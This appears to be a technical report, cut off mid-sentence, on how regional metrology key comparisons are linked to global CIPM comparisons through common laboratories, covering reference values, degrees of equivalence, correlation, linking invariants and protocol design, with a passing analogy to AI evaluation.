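# Linking regional measurement comparisons to global ones through common laboratories, and what this offers AI evaluation

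## Key comparisons and why regional ones have to be linked

National metrology institutes (NMIs) keep their countries' measurement standards, such as the reference masses, resistors, voltage sources, lamps and gas mixtures from which other laboratories in the country take their values. In a key comparison, several NMIs measure the same object, or samples of the same material, and compare their results. Some key comparisons are global, and others take place within one region under a regional metrology organization (RMO), such as EURAMET in Europe, APMP in Asia-Pacific, SIM in the Americas or COOMET in Eurasia. Linking uses laboratories that took part in both a regional comparison and the global one to put the regional results on the same scale as the global results.

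The need for this comes largely from trade. A manufacturer whose pressure gauge has a calibration certificate from one country wants customers and regulators elsewhere to accept the certificate without a second calibration, and about a hundred countries want such acceptance for the certificates they issue. The most direct way to justify it would be for all their institutes to measure the same object, but a travelling object can visit only a few laboratories. *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), the rulebook of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), typically allows at most three institutes per region when a transfer standard (the object, instrument or sample that participants measure) passes from one laboratory to the next. The whole tour should take no more than eighteen months unless circumstances are exceptional. With six regional organizations, that makes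 eighteen laboratories with a month each. At that pace, a hundred laboratories would need more than eight years, and few objects would remain unchanged through so many shipments. Bodies in different countries that evaluate AI models face the same difficulty, since they also run separate tests on separate occasions and want results that others can use.

### The arrangement behind the comparisons

In 1999 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises the BIPM, drew up a Mutual Recognition Arrangement, the CIPM MRA. Under it, participating institutes recognize each other's national standards and the certificates based on them. To gain this recognition, each institute declares its Calibration and Measurement Capabilities (CMCs), which state what it can measure and how well, and experts from its own and other regions review them. Comparison results are a main part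 of the evidence. The BIPM publishes both the capabilities and the comparison results in its key comparison database, the KCDB. In late 2026, the BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* page listed 262 participants and 26,436 capabilities.

If an institute's comparison result contradicts a capability it has published, its regional organization has ninety days to send the responsible committees a plan to correct the problem. If the plan has not resolved the problem within six months of when it was detected, the regional organization must ask for the capability to be "greyed out", or temporarily removed from the database. The institute can then no longer present it as internationally recognized.

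### Global, regional and bilateral comparisons

A CIPM key comparison is global and tests the principal techniques of a field such as mass, temperature or electricity. Either the BIPM or the CIPM Consultative Committee responsible for the field runs it. Participation is normally open to the committee's members, which are the laboratories with the highest technical competence and experience.

The BIPM keeps some of its comparisons open indefinitely. An institute sends its standard or sample to the BIPM when it is ready, and the results accumulate. Thomas's *The BIPM key comparison database (KCDB)*, which describes the database as of April 2005, reports that 14 laboratories had sent in 35 samples of the radioactive isotope yttrium-88 since 1976. The BIPM can compare samples that arrive decades apart because its ionization chambers are very stable.

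A regional key comparison extends a CIPM key comparison to more institutes. An RMO can start one only when a CIPM comparison with the same protocol already exists or has been decided on, and the Consultative Committee must approve it in advance. All members of the region may take part, as may outside institutes if the RMO agrees. Regional comparisons matter most to the Associates of the General Conference on Weights and Measures, which are states and economies without full membership. There were 39 of them in August 2021 (Picard, Maniguet and Werhahn, 2021, *Report on the KCDB to the 44th Meeting of the JCRB*). Their institutes enter CIPM comparisons only in exceptional cases, so a regional comparison is usually their only way to get a globally recognized result.

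Subsequent bilateral comparisons are for institutes that were not ready when the main comparison took place, or that obtained a result they consider unrepresentative of their standards. An institute can withdraw a bad result only if the cause lies outside its own performance, such as a malfunction of the transfer standard. But it can ask the pilot institute (which runs the comparison) or another participant for a new comparison between the two of them, which follows the same procedure as the original. The BIPM registers this as a separate comparison, generally with ".1" or ".2" at the end of its identifier.

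Supplementary comparisons cover needs that key comparisons do not, and pilot studies are for new fields or for training. Neither has to connect to a global reference value, and they rarely come up in the rest of this report.

### The reference value and the degree of equivalence

A CIPM key comparison produces a key comparison reference value (KCRV), the agreed value against which the BIPM expresses every participant's result. The BIPM considers it a close approximation of the true value. The method for calculating it varies. Thomas found that 40% of the reference values published by 2005 were arithmetic means of the participants' results, mostly because of the large number of radioactivity comparisons. Other comparisons used a weighted mean, sometimes with a cap on the weight of laboratories whose stated uncertainties looked too small for the state of the art. A comparison of 50 kg mass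 standards used the median, which is less sensitive to outliers. In some electrical comparisons the value came from the BIPM's own standard, and for many gas mixtures it came from the pilot laboratory, which knew the composition of each cylinder from weighing its ingredients. For one comparison of temperature fixed points, the committee concluded that it could not safely estimate a reference value and published only the differences between pairs of laboratories.

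Some statistical terms are necessary before the results make sense. The standard uncertainty of a result, u, is one standard deviation. The expanded uncertainty, U, is a multiple of it:

U = k × u, with k usually equal to 2

An interval of plus or minus U around the result then covers about 95% of the plausible values. The factor 2 is a convention. Possolo, a statistician at the US metrology institute NIST who led a task group on the statistics of key comparisons, cautioned in *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2* (2021) against using it automatically, because an uncertainty based on few observations needs a larger factor.

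A weighted mean gives more influence to the more precise results. Each result x receives the weight w = 1/u², and the reference value R and its standard uncertainty are:

R = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

u(R) = 1 / √(w₁ + w₂ + …)

The degree of equivalence of a laboratory consists of two numbers: its deviation from the reference value, d = x − R, and the expanded uncertainty of that deviation, U(d). Both are needed. A deviation of 30 micrograms may be unremarkable for one laboratory and alarming for another, depending on the uncertainty that each has claimed. The normalized error puts the two numbers into one:

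En = d / U(d)

A size above 1 counts as unsatisfactory because the deviation is then larger than its uncertainty can reasonably explain. About one sound result in twenty will exceed 1 by chance.

Suppose that laboratories A, B and C measure a mass standard of nominally 1 kg. In this example, which uses invented figures, the weighted mean of their results is 60 micrograms above 1 kg, with a standard uncertainty of 8.2 micrograms. The arithmetic mean is 65 micrograms above 1 kg. Laboratory D measures the same standard, but its result is not used to calculate the reference value, as is usual for an Associate's institute in a CIPM comparison.

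| Laboratory | Result x | Standard uncertainty u | Deviation d | Expanded uncertainty U(d) | En |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 10 | −5 | 11.5 | −0.43 |
| B | 90 | 20 | +30 | 36.5 | 0.82 |
| C | 50 | 20 | −10 | 36.5 | −0.27 |
| D | 100 | 15 | +40 | 34.2 | 1.17 |

B and D are about equally far from the reference value, but only D has a problem, because it claimed a smaller uncertainty than B and its result is off by more than that uncertainty.

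The values of U(d) in the table depend on correlation. The correlation coefficient r is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how far the errors of two results move together. For the difference between two results a and b, the rule is:

u²(a − b) = u²(a) + u²(b) − 2 × r × u(a) × u(b)

Errors that the two results share cancel in the difference, and the last term accounts for this. D did not contribute to the reference value, so r is zero and the two squared uncertainties add. A's result carries two thirds of the weight in the mean, so an error in A pulls the reference value in the same direction. For a laboratory that contributed to a weighted mean, and whose errors are independent of the other participants' errors, the formula reduces to u²(d) = u²(x) − u²(R). A's expanded uncertainty is therefore 11.5, rather than the 25.8 that a plain sum would give. Thomas noted that some comparison reports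 still use a plus sign, as a conservative estimate.

Correlation between a laboratory's errors becomes more important once there are two comparisons. If a laboratory has a standard uncertainty of 10 in each and its errors are unrelated, the difference between its two results has a standard uncertainty of 14. If its errors are mostly the same both times (r = 0.9), that falls to 4.5. A laboratory with a consistent error can therefore link two comparisons better than one that is usually closer to the true value but less repeatable.

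Two laboratories can also compare their results directly. The difference between A and B is 35 micrograms, with an expanded uncertainty of 45 micrograms, and the reference value cancels out of the calculation. This difference is the one that matters to a customer in B's country who receives a certificate from A's country. It is easy to obtain only if both laboratories have measured the same object.

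### What a regional comparison lacks on its own

A regional comparison normally uses its own transfer standard. If an institute in Asia-Pacific reports 40 micrograms for one mass and an institute in Europe reports 70 for another, the two numbers cannot be compared directly, because the masses differ. Each participant can see how far its result is from its region's average, but this would not reveal an error shared by the whole region. Such an error could arise if the members learned the same technique, bought the same equipment, or take their values from the same larger institute.

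A laboratory that took part in both comparisons can link them. In the example above, laboratory A was 5 micrograms below the reference value. Suppose that it then joins a regional comparison and comes out 20 micrograms below the regional average. If A's own error has stayed the same, the regional average must be 15 micrograms above the reference value, and a regional participant 4 micrograms above that average is 19 micrograms above the reference value. That participant's result can then be compared with the result of every laboratory in the global comparison, even though it never measured the object that circulated globally. The comparison is only as good as the assumption that A's error did not change.

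In the APMP's yttrium-88 comparison, for example, Japan's institute, NMIJ, filled ampoules with the same radioactive solution and sent them to the participants. It measured one more ampoule and sent it to the BIPM, which determined its value on the scale of the long-running global comparison. Because all the ampoules contained the same solution, the organizers could use the BIPM's single measurement to convert every APMP result to the global scale and compare it with the reference value of 6893 kilobecquerels.

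### The rules on linking

The rules are in the BIPM's document CIPM MRA-G-11. Version 1.1, dated 18 January 2021, still appears to be in force. In April 2021, a task group proposed a version 1.2 that left the basic rule on linking unchanged. The proposed changes concerned statistics, such as when a committee may do without a reference value and when it should choose its method of analysis.

BIPM requires regional key comparisons to be linked to the corresponding CIPM comparison "by means of joint participants", because without them global equivalence is not demonstrated. One joint participant is enough, but at least two are recommended. In the example, if A is the only link and its scale has shifted by 10 micrograms since the global comparison, every regional result moves by 10 micrograms, and nothing in the data would reveal the shift. With a second linking laboratory, the shift would show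 up as a disagreement between the two. Which laboratories are suitable as links is decided at the planning stage.

Only a CIPM key comparison yields a KCRV. The regional average is used provisionally in the calculation, and regional results do not change the global value, however many laboratories took part or however good they are. As Thomas described it, the reference value and its uncertainty remain the same for the whole family of comparisons, and the link only adds laboratories to the existing table and graph. This is practical because if each regional comparison changed the reference value, every earlier participant's published degree of equivalence would also change, and so might the standing of the capabilities that depend on it.

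A degree of equivalence from a linked regional comparison has the same status as one from the original CIPM comparison. An institute that has only taken part regionally can therefore use it as evidence for its capabilities on equal terms with the members of a Consultative Committee. But the link adds its own uncertainty, so the linked laboratory generally has a larger expanded uncertainty than it would have had from a direct comparison.

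Linking laboratories take part in both comparisons and so obtain two results. In 2005 the database still showed two degrees of equivalence for institutes that had measured ethanol in air in both the global and the European comparison. Russia's VNIIM had obtained quite different results in the two, and Thomas thought showing both could be an advantage, since the more recent result might be the one to retain. Under the present rules each institute has only one degree of equivalence per measurand (the quantity being compared), and a linking institute keeps the one from the original comparison, even if it does better in the regional one. This rule also keeps the calculation coherent, because the link treats the laboratory's global result as the fixed point.

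The protocol of a regional comparison should follow that of the CIPM comparison and include the linking method, so that participants know the method before they measure. The final report should give the linking procedure and its uncertainty. The Consultative Committee, rather than the region, approves the link.

### How many comparisons are linked

By April 2005, five and a half years after the arrangement began, the database listed 24 regional key comparisons linked to their global counterparts, 15 from EUROMET (EURAMET's predecessor) and 9 from APMP. Thomas also counted nine radioactivity comparisons run by a Consultative Committee and linked to the BIPM's ongoing series, and four subsequent bilateral comparisons, which brought the total to 37. These belonged to 29 families, each built around one global comparison. In 23 of the families, only one comparison was linked to the global one.

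The most recent explicit count seems to be in Thomas (2009), *KCDB Report to the 23rd JCRB Meeting*. By September 2009 the database contained the results of 104 regional key comparisons (45 from EUROMET, 36 from APMP, 13 from SIM and 10 from COOMET) and 24 linked bilateral comparisons. The report describes only the bilateral comparisons as linked, but regional key comparisons published in this form normally are too. The most complete family of comparisons was for calibrating laboratory microphones. In 2005 its SIM report was still a draft and its APMP comparison was in progress. By 2009 six regional comparisons were linked to the same global one, and a single graph could show all their participants together at 250 and 1000 hertz.

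Later figures count all registered comparisons, whether or not they are linked. *KCDB Report to the 29th JCRB Meeting* (Thomas, 2012) gives numbers for each organization that add up to 325 regional key comparisons, out of 811 key comparisons of all kinds. For August 2021, Picard and colleagues gave 464 out of 1097, and by late 2026 the total for all kinds had reached 1292. The number of links has presumably grown too, but these totals don't show it. In September 2009, only 104 of the 254 registered regional key comparisons had published results. Some of the others predated the arrangement and will never have any. Others may have stalled. Picard and colleagues reported that several pilot institutes had not replied to automatic requests for an update, and suspected that nobody was still coordinating some of the comparisons.

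## Planning a regional comparison so that it can be linked

To link a regional comparison to the global one, an organizer has to settle most of the details before the first measurement. If no suitable laboratory takes part in both comparisons, or if the laboratories measure different things in the two comparisons, no later calculation can fix the problem. The organizer first decides how the comparisons will connect, because this determines which laboratories can link them and what the protocol must require.

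### A global comparison with regional branches

In the classical arrangement, regional comparisons are linked to one CIPM key comparison. The comparisons of electric power at 50 and 60 hertz are a large example. Each participant calibrates a travelling power meter and reports its error at several power factors, in microwatts per volt-ampere (µW/VA), or parts per million of the voltage multiplied by the current. The power factor is the fraction of voltage times current that a circuit uses as real power. It is 1.0 for a simple heater, and lower when the current runs ahead of the voltage ("lead") or behind it ("lag").

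The Consultative Committee for Electricity and Magnetism (CCEM) ran the global comparison CCEM-K5 from 1996 to 2000 with 15 institutes. Four regional comparisons connect to it. BIPM's *CCEM-K5, EUROMET.EM-K5, EUROMET.EM-K5.1 and SIM.EM-K5* lists the linking laboratories for the European and American branches, and Velychko's *Linking of Results of Key Comparisons CCEM-K5 and COOMET.EM-K5* (2018) lists those for the Eurasian branch. The last column gives the number of results each branch adds to Velychko's graph for a power factor of 1.0.

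| Regional comparison | Linking laboratories | Results added |
|---|---|---|
| EUROMET.EM-K5 | PTB (Germany), NPL (United Kingdom), IEN (Italy, now INRIM) | 13 |
| EUROMET.EM-K5.1 | PTB | 11 |
| SIM.EM-K5 | NIST (United States), NRC (Canada), INTI (Argentina), INMETRO (Brazil), CENAM (Mexico) | 3 |
| COOMET.EM-K5 | VNIIM (Russia), NIM (China) | 9 |

Some institutes took part in more than one branch, so the 51 results on the graph come from 44 institutes. Only 15 of these had to take part in the global comparison. The reference value stays fixed, so results from different decades also remain comparable. Turkey's institute, UME, appears three times, and its expanded uncertainty fell from 77 µW/VA in the first European comparison to 25 µW/VA in the second.

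The advantage of this shape is its simplicity, since every branch needs a connection only to the centre and each laboratory ends up with a deviation from the same number. A region that has few linking laboratories of its own can invite them from elsewhere. According to the *Final report on COOMET key comparison of power (COOMET.EM-K5)*, thirteen laboratories took part in the Eurasian comparison, including members of the European, Asia-Pacific, Gulf and African organizations.

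The disadvantage is that the regions depend on the timing of the global comparison. EUROMET had spent a long time characterizing and modifying a travelling standard for small alternating voltages, and had just begun its first loop of measurements, when the CCEM decided to hold a global comparison, CCEM-K11. EUROMET suspended its own comparison until the global one was complete. Such a wait can last years. Measurements in the second global round of power comparisons ran from March 2018 to August 2022. BIPM's *CIPM MRA COMPARISON REPORTS* attributes delays to customs problems, the Covid pandemic and requests from two institutes to measure again.

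### A permanent reference

Regions avoid this wait if the centre of the network is an instrument that is always available. The BIPM's reference system for radioactivity works this way. When a sample arrives, the BIPM places it in an ionization chamber, a gas-filled vessel in which radiation produces an electric current. The BIPM then compares the current I with the current I(Ra) from its own radium-226 source and calculates an equivalent activity E from the activity A that the laboratory has declared:

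E = A × I(Ra) / I

This makes the result independent of the sample's strength. Thomas reported that the yttrium-88 samples ranged from about 400 kilobecquerels to 29 megabecquerels, but a stronger sample also produces a proportionally larger current, so the ratio is the same for all of them if the laboratories have measured correctly. A laboratory that overstates the activity by 1% gets an equivalent activity that is 1% too high.

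In the APMP comparison of yttrium-88, the link was the one ampoule that Japan's NMIJ sent to the BIPM. If a is the activity per gram that a laboratory found, the conversion for participant i amounts to:

E(i) = E(NMIJ) × a(i) / a(NMIJ)

NMIJ's measurement of the activity appears twice here. If NMIJ had overstated it by 0.5%, both E(NMIJ) and a(NMIJ) would be 0.5% too high, and the error would cancel. The link therefore depends on the BIPM's chamber, the mass of solution in the ampoule, and whether all the ampoules contained the same solution, but not on how well NMIJ measures radioactivity. This requirement is much weaker than the one in the power comparisons, where PTB's errors must stay the same from one comparison to the next.

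With a single ampoule, nobody would notice if it differed from the others. Organizers sometimes send several ampoules, or all of them, to the BIPM and base the conversion on the mean. NMIJ's result went into the global comparison's table and not the APMP table, so it did not count twice.

The APMP participants made all their measurements within a few months, without waiting for any other comparison. Where a permanent reference exists, this arrangement is hard to improve on. The BIPM also keeps a voltage standard based on the Josephson effect, which produces a voltage from a frequency and fundamental constants, with an uncertainty of 0.1 nanovolts at about 1 volt. It used this standard in a EUROMET comparison to provide the link for 13 more laboratories. Of the 29 families that Thomas listed in 2005, 16 were centred on a permanent BIPM comparison, but 15 of those were in radioactivity. For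 most other quantities, nobody has an instrument that is stable enough and can accept everyone's samples.

### Overlapping regional comparisons

Most comparisons in length metrology have no permanent reference, and the field has little use for a central one. Participants measure objects such as gauge blocks, which are blocks of accurately known length that workshops use to set other instruments. Meli and Thalmann (2020), in *Comparison scheme applied in dimensional metrology*, explain why the classical arrangement suits these objects badly. The objects differ from one comparison to the next, they wear and get damaged, and not every institute can fully correct for their imperfections. The measurement uncertainties are also several orders of magnitude larger than the uncertainty in realizing the metre. A reference value therefore describes one imperfect object and gives little information about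 national standards, so there is little reason to carry it over to a different object in another region.

The classical arrangement also affects which comparison laboratories want to join. Because a link adds uncertainty, very good laboratories prefer to join the global comparison directly, and Meli and Thalmann report that it then has too many participants. This is made worse by the expense, since an institute that runs a comparison has to do without expensive objects for about three years.

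The Consultative Committee for Length (CCL) allows regional comparisons to be linked to each other without a global comparison. The regional organizations run the comparisons and admit participants from other regions. Any two comparisons must share at least two competent laboratories, and a CCL working group coordinates the timetable to make this possible. According to Lewis and Eves (2022), in *Running of MRA comparisons in length metrology*, the CCL members among the participants form a "virtual CCL comparison" that can be used for linking if needed.

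This gives all the comparisons equal status and lets laboratories group themselves by accuracy as well as by region. In the European comparison EUROMET.L-K4.2005, for example, the organizers ran two groups with the same protocol at different levels of uncertainty. A laboratory that needs a result can join whichever regional comparison starts next. A field with no global comparison yet could also begin this way.

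Without a global comparison, the need for common laboratories grows quickly with the number of regional comparisons. Six regional comparisons need only six links to a global one. Linked directly to each other, they form 15 pairs, and each pair needs two common laboratories. Two institutes that took part in all six would be enough, but each would have to measure six times.

The scheme also gives up the overall reference value, which makes it somewhat less rigorous. The CCL accepts visual linking, in which the organizers draw both comparisons on one graph, each relative to its own reference value, and consider them linked if the common laboratories, typically two or three, agree with the reference value both times. Suppose that a common laboratory has an expanded uncertainty of 50 nanometres and is 40 nanometres below one reference value and 40 above the other. It passes both times, but if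 its own error has not changed, the two reference values are 80 nanometres apart. Two laboratories that exactly match the reference values in their own regions could then disagree by that much. Visual linking is therefore convincing only if the common laboratories have small uncertainties. The CCL also accepts distributed linking, in which the results of the common laboratories influence both reference values. Krystek and Bosse (2015), in *A Bayesian approach to the linking of key comparisons*, derived a version that treats neither comparison as primary.

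The CIPM questioned whether the scheme met the rules of the Mutual Recognition Arrangement, and Meli and Thalmann wrote their document partly to gain acceptance for it. They argue that the classical arrangement works much less neatly in practice than on paper, because the delay between a global comparison and its regional branches is sometimes as long as the interval until the next global round. The point about timing is fair, but it doesn't address the loss of a common reference value. The CCL keeps a worldwide comparison of stabilized lasers, CCL-K11, as the fundamental comparison for the national standards of length. Its other comparisons test whether institutes can do what they claim, and a common reference value matters less for that.

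### How many linking laboratories, and which ones

In some fields, committees require more than the formal minimum of one joint participant. The Consultative Committee for Photometry and Radiometry (CCPR) covers measurements of light, such as the output of lamps and the response of detectors. Its *Guidelines for RMO PR Key Comparisons* (2014) generally require two link laboratories. One is enough when only two participants need a link, and the organizers then treat the exercise as two simultaneous bilateral comparisons.

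More linking laboratories also make the link somewhat more precise. The organizers of a linked comparison calculate a linking invariant, the amount they add to a regional result to estimate what that laboratory would have reported in the CIPM comparison. Based on the figures in BIPM's *Linking the Results of Key Comparison CCEM-K5 and EUROMET.EM-K5* (2006), using PTB alone in the first European power comparison would have given this amount an expanded uncertainty of 24.6 µW/VA at a power factor of 1.0. Including IEN and NPL reduced the uncertainty to 19.5 µW/VA. PTB still carried 63% of the weight because its uncertainties were smaller. The main benefit of including the other two was that their results could have revealed a shift in PTB's scale. The second European comparison had no such check because PTB was the only laboratory that had also taken part in CCEM-K5.

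The organizer should judge a linking laboratory's competence by its consistency before its accuracy, because a constant error largely cancels. CCPR asks for small uncertainties from random effects and a scale that is stable between the two comparisons. Membership of a Consultative Committee does not guarantee this. Meli and Thalmann point out that CCL members are not the most competent laboratories for every quantity. For a European comparison of 10-volt standards, the organizers used only the common participants with their own Josephson standard. If an institute takes its volt from another institute, its results may shift whenever the other's do, and its link would then partly reflect the other institute's work.

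The organizer also has to decide whether the pilot laboratory should be one of the links. CCPR prefers a pilot that took part in the global comparison but does not require it. If the pilot took part, a participant's result is linked to the reference value in two steps, from participant to pilot and from pilot to reference value. If it did not, the calculation needs a third step between these, from the pilot to a link laboratory, and the pilot's random errors enter once more. CCPR therefore wants the pilot, too, to have small random uncertainties, while its systematic ones matter less.

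### How long a gap is tolerable

Ideally, a linking laboratory would measure for both comparisons in the same week. In the first European power comparison, IEN and NPL made both sets of measurements at practically the same time, so BIPM could use the scatter of their readings to estimate how much they might have changed.

The Eurasian branch is at the other extreme. BIPM's *CCEM-K5, EUROMET.EM-K5, EUROMET.EM-K5.1, SIM.EM-K5 and COOMET.EM-K5* gives its measurement dates as 2016 to 2018, at least 16 years after CCEM-K5 ended. Velychko justified the link by noting that VNIIM and NIM had not significantly changed their methods. He put the standard uncertainty from their imperfect reproducibility at 1.1 µW/VA for VNIIM and 2.5 to 3.0 µW/VA for NIM.

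The two linking laboratories' results disagree by more than imperfect reproducibility alone would explain. At a power factor of 0.5 lag, VNIIM's result was 25 µW/VA below the reference value in CCEM-K5 and 3.3 above the regional one in the COOMET comparison, while NIM's went from 14 below to 3 below. The linking invariant is therefore −28.3 from VNIIM's results and −11.0 from NIM's, a disagreement of 17.3. At the other four power factors they disagree by 13 to 19. Imperfect reproducibility alone would typically produce a disagreement of about 4. Velychko's link is still consistent with these results because he also included the much larger uncertainties of the laboratories' results in the two comparisons, which together allow for typical disagreements of 14 to 17. This larger allowance looks more realistic over such a long gap, because the reference resistors, the equipment and the staff's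 habits may have changed even though the method did not. An organizer could ask the linking laboratories for evidence from the years in between, such as the calibration history of their reference standards.

CCPR requires the scale to have been stable, regardless of the number of years. This seems right, because stability varies so much between fields and laboratories. Whether a gap is acceptable depends on how far the laboratory may have drifted during it, compared with the uncertainty that the regional participants need. If the laboratory could have drifted by 1 part per million a year, a ten-year gap may be acceptable for participants who claim uncertainties of 50 parts per million, but not for those who claim 5.

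CCPR also wants regions to link to the most recent completed comparison of the quantity. For COOMET this was still the one from the 1990s. The second global round of power measurements began in March 2018, and Velychko's report appeared that December. Using the old link with a generous uncertainty was probably better than waiting for the new round, which would have left COOMET's institutes without a linked result for several more years.

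### Why an institute may not want to serve

A linking laboratory does extra work, sometimes a lot, for the benefit of others. EURAMET's *EUROMET.EM K5.1*, on the second European power comparison, describes how the organizers proposed PTB as the linking laboratory and also asked it to measure the travelling standard as often as the pilot did, so that they could estimate the standard's drift. PTB had already piloted the previous comparison.

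The linking laboratory gets very little in return. It keeps its degree of equivalence from the global comparison, so even an excellent result does not improve its published standing. But a poor result is visible to all participants and may raise questions about capabilities the laboratory has already published. The laboratories best suited to linking are usually those with good results in the global comparison, and they have the least to gain from measuring again.

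The committees differ on whether a laboratory can refuse to serve as a link. CCPR requires every participant in its global comparison to serve its own region as a link laboratory at least once in each round if the region asks. In the electrical comparisons, laboratories could refuse. In the first European power comparison, each of the four common laboratories had to say whether its results should contribute to the link and, if so, how reproducible its measurements were. Sweden's institute, SP, proposed leaving its results out. According to Thomas, one of the seven common participants in an earlier comparison of capacitance standards did the same.

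Letting laboratories volunteer as links makes use of what each one knows about itself, such as whether it has moved to a new building or replaced its equipment, which nobody else might be aware of. But the laboratories estimated their own reproducibility after both measurements, when they could see how well their two results agreed. At a power factor of 1.0, SP had been 1 µW/VA above the reference value in CCEM-K5 and 39.6 below the European one. This implies a linking invariant of about 41, while the other three laboratories gave between −1 and 16. If SP's result had been weighted on the same basis as the others, the linking invariant would have been about 15 instead of 9.4, and every European result at that power factor would have moved up by about 5. This shift is small compared with the uncertainties of most participants, which were between 40 and 170. Still, a link that rests only on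 laboratories whose results happened to agree will look better than it is. Organizers can avoid the problem by choosing the linking laboratories before the measurements, and CCPR requires the protocol to name them.

### What the protocol has to fix

A regional protocol should repeat the global one, mainly in what participants measure rather than how they measure it. BIPM states that a comparison tests each institute's standards as the institute realizes them, so participants do not have to adopt identical conditions. For the newer European power comparison, EURAMET's *Key comparison of 50/60 Hz power* specifies two travelling meters of the same model, at 120 and 240 volts, 5 amperes and 53 hertz, with five power factors at each voltage. Participants let the meter warm up for at least four hours and report the average of at least five sets of measurements, switching the meter off for a minute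 between sets. Within these limits, each laboratory uses the same method as it does for its paying customers, which is sensible because the purpose is to test the service those customers receive.

The values to be measured have to match those in the global comparison, since a laboratory's error can depend on them. In the first European power comparison, the linking invariant was +9.4 µW/VA at a power factor of 1.0. It was negative with a leading current (−9.6 at a power factor of 0.5 and −13.2 at zero) and positive with a lagging current (+17.0 and +6.6 at the same power factors). A small error in timing the current against the voltage would produce such a change of sign. Each figure is uncertain by about 9 µW/VA, so the exact values shouldn't be given much weight, but a link calculated at one power factor clearly could not be used at another. The SIM comparison has a link at only three of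 the five power factors, 1.0, 0.5 lead and 0.5 lag.

Many transfer standards cannot be matched exactly, because no two lamps are equally bright. CCPR therefore distinguishes between absolute and relative comparisons, and the protocol should specify which applies. Suppose that a laboratory measures 202 candelas for a 200-candela lamp. In an absolute comparison, its error is 2 candelas, and the link uses the same 2 candelas for a 300-candela lamp. In a relative comparison, its error is 1%, which would be 3 candelas for the second lamp. A constant relative error is usually the better assumption if the error comes from an instrument's scale, and a constant absolute error if it comes from a fixed offset.

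The protocol should also let the organizers detect when a transfer standard changes while it travels. CCPR allows either the pilot to measure the standard before and after each participant does, or each participant to measure it before and after the pilot does. In the European power comparison, the participants form two loops, each with its own meter, and PTB measures both meters repeatedly. Without these measurements, the organizers could not tell a drifting meter from a laboratory's error and would have no common basis for comparing the two loops.

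The protocol should specify the linking method because participants may change their minds about which method is fair once they know the results. The choice of weights and the treatment of a doubtful laboratory can move all the linked results up or down, and each participant can easily work out which choices favour it. EURAMET settled the method by citing a March 2011 document that describes how the previous link was made, and by adopting the same analysis.

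Linking laboratories have to supply more information than the other participants, because the organizers need to know which of their errors were the same in both comparisons. CCPR asks for an uncertainty budget, a list of all the contributions to a result's uncertainty, that marks each contribution as correlated or uncorrelated between rounds of measurements. Laboratories must submit it no later than their final results. Suppose that a laboratory has a relative standard uncertainty of 0.3% from its reference lamp, which it used both times, and 0.1% from effects that vary from one occasion to the next. The correlation coefficient between its two results is then:

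r = 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.9

Krystek and Bosse require every common laboratory to provide the covariance between its two results, which is their correlation coefficient, r, multiplied by both standard uncertainties.

The more familiar division of uncertainties into Type A and Type B is a poor substitute. Type A covers what a laboratory estimates from the scatter of repeated readings, and Type B covers everything else, such as the uncertainty on a calibration certificate. BIPM could treat the Type A part of IEN's and NPL's uncertainties as the part that varied, because each laboratory had measured for both comparisons at the same time. When more time passes between the measurements, some Type B contributions vary too. If the laboratory has had its reference lamp recalibrated in the meantime, part of the 0.3% is no longer common to both results. The protocol should therefore include questions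 about what has changed since the global comparison and where each laboratory's values come from. A regional participant that takes its values from one of the linking laboratories shares some of that laboratory's errors.

Under CCPR's rules, a participant that misses the deadline for its results faces disqualification unless it has a good reason, such as a failed transfer standard. If this happened to one of two link laboratories, the comparison would have only one link left, so a third is a useful reserve. In the European power comparison, participants pay for shipping and are responsible for insurance while the meter is with them, and the Dutch, German, British and French institutes (VSL, PTB, NPL and LNE) share the organization. Dividing the work this way should make it easier to find institutes willing to serve.

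### Joining comparisons without a calculated link

In some fields, organizers can put regional results on the global graph without any correction. For gas mixtures, each participant has its own reference value from weighing the ingredients of its cylinder, and its deviation from that value means the same in every comparison. Thomas described how organizers joined three comparisons of ethanol in air, at a nominal 120 micromoles per mole, by placing all the deviations in one table. For this to work, the concentrations must be very close, and the common laboratories should have similar deviations in both comparisons. The second condition tests the weighing, since a pilot that prepared one batch badly would otherwise shift everyone's result.

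The comparisons of DC voltage ratio went further, because nobody knew the correct value beforehand. Participants in CCEM-K8 measured how accurately a travelling device divides 1000 volts, or 100 volts, down to 10 volts. Fifteen laboratories took part in the global comparison and 19 in the European one. The organizers calculated an arithmetic mean for each comparison. They treated the two means as equivalent, so they took a European laboratory's deviation from the European mean as its deviation from the global reference value. Italy's IEN piloted both comparisons, but nobody used its results to calculate a correction.

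The organizers argued that systematic errors were unlikely to affect either mean, because many laboratories had measured the same travelling standard by different methods. Simple statistics support them as far as random differences between laboratories are concerned. If the laboratories' results are independent and have a standard deviation s, the two means should differ by about:

s × √(1/15 + 1/19) = 0.35 × s

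Including this would increase a typical laboratory's uncertainty by only about 6%. An error common to all the methods would also do no harm if it affected both means equally. The danger is an effect on only one of the comparisons, such as a change in the travelling standard between them, which the statistics cannot rule out. IEN's repeated measurements as pilot were the natural place to look for such an effect.

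Voltage ratio is also an unusually favourable quantity. A ratio has no unit, so an institute can establish it without taking its values from anyone else, and the errors of different laboratories are more likely to be independent. If most participants in a region take their values from the same larger institute, 19 laboratories may provide little more independent information than one. The number of laboratories matters too, because with five in each comparison the two means would typically differ by 0.63 × s, which would be hard to justify ignoring.

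## Calculating the link

When both comparisons are complete, the organizers have the global results and their reference value, the regional results, and two results from each linking laboratory. From these they estimate what each regional participant would have reported in the global comparison. With one linking laboratory, this takes one subtraction and one addition. The calculation is more complicated when there are several linking laboratories, several transfer standards or errors that laboratories share.

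### One linking laboratory

Let x be the linking laboratory's result in the CIPM comparison and y its result in the regional one. The linking invariant is:

h = x − y

A regional participant i that reported y(i) then has this deviation from the KCRV:

d(i) = y(i) + h − KCRV

*Analysis of a regional metrology organization key comparison* (Cox and Shirono, 2023) uses comparisons of liquid volume at 20 litres as a worked example. The transfer standard is a metal pipette, and participants determine how much water it delivers at 20 °C, including what drips out in the 60 seconds after it empties. According to BIPM's *Key comparison CCM.FF-K4* (2011), eight institutes took part in the global comparison from December 2003 to February 2005, and ten in the APMP comparison in 2006 and 2007. Mexico's CENAM and Australia's NMIA took part in both. Cox and Shirono give all results in millilitres above or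 below 20 litres.

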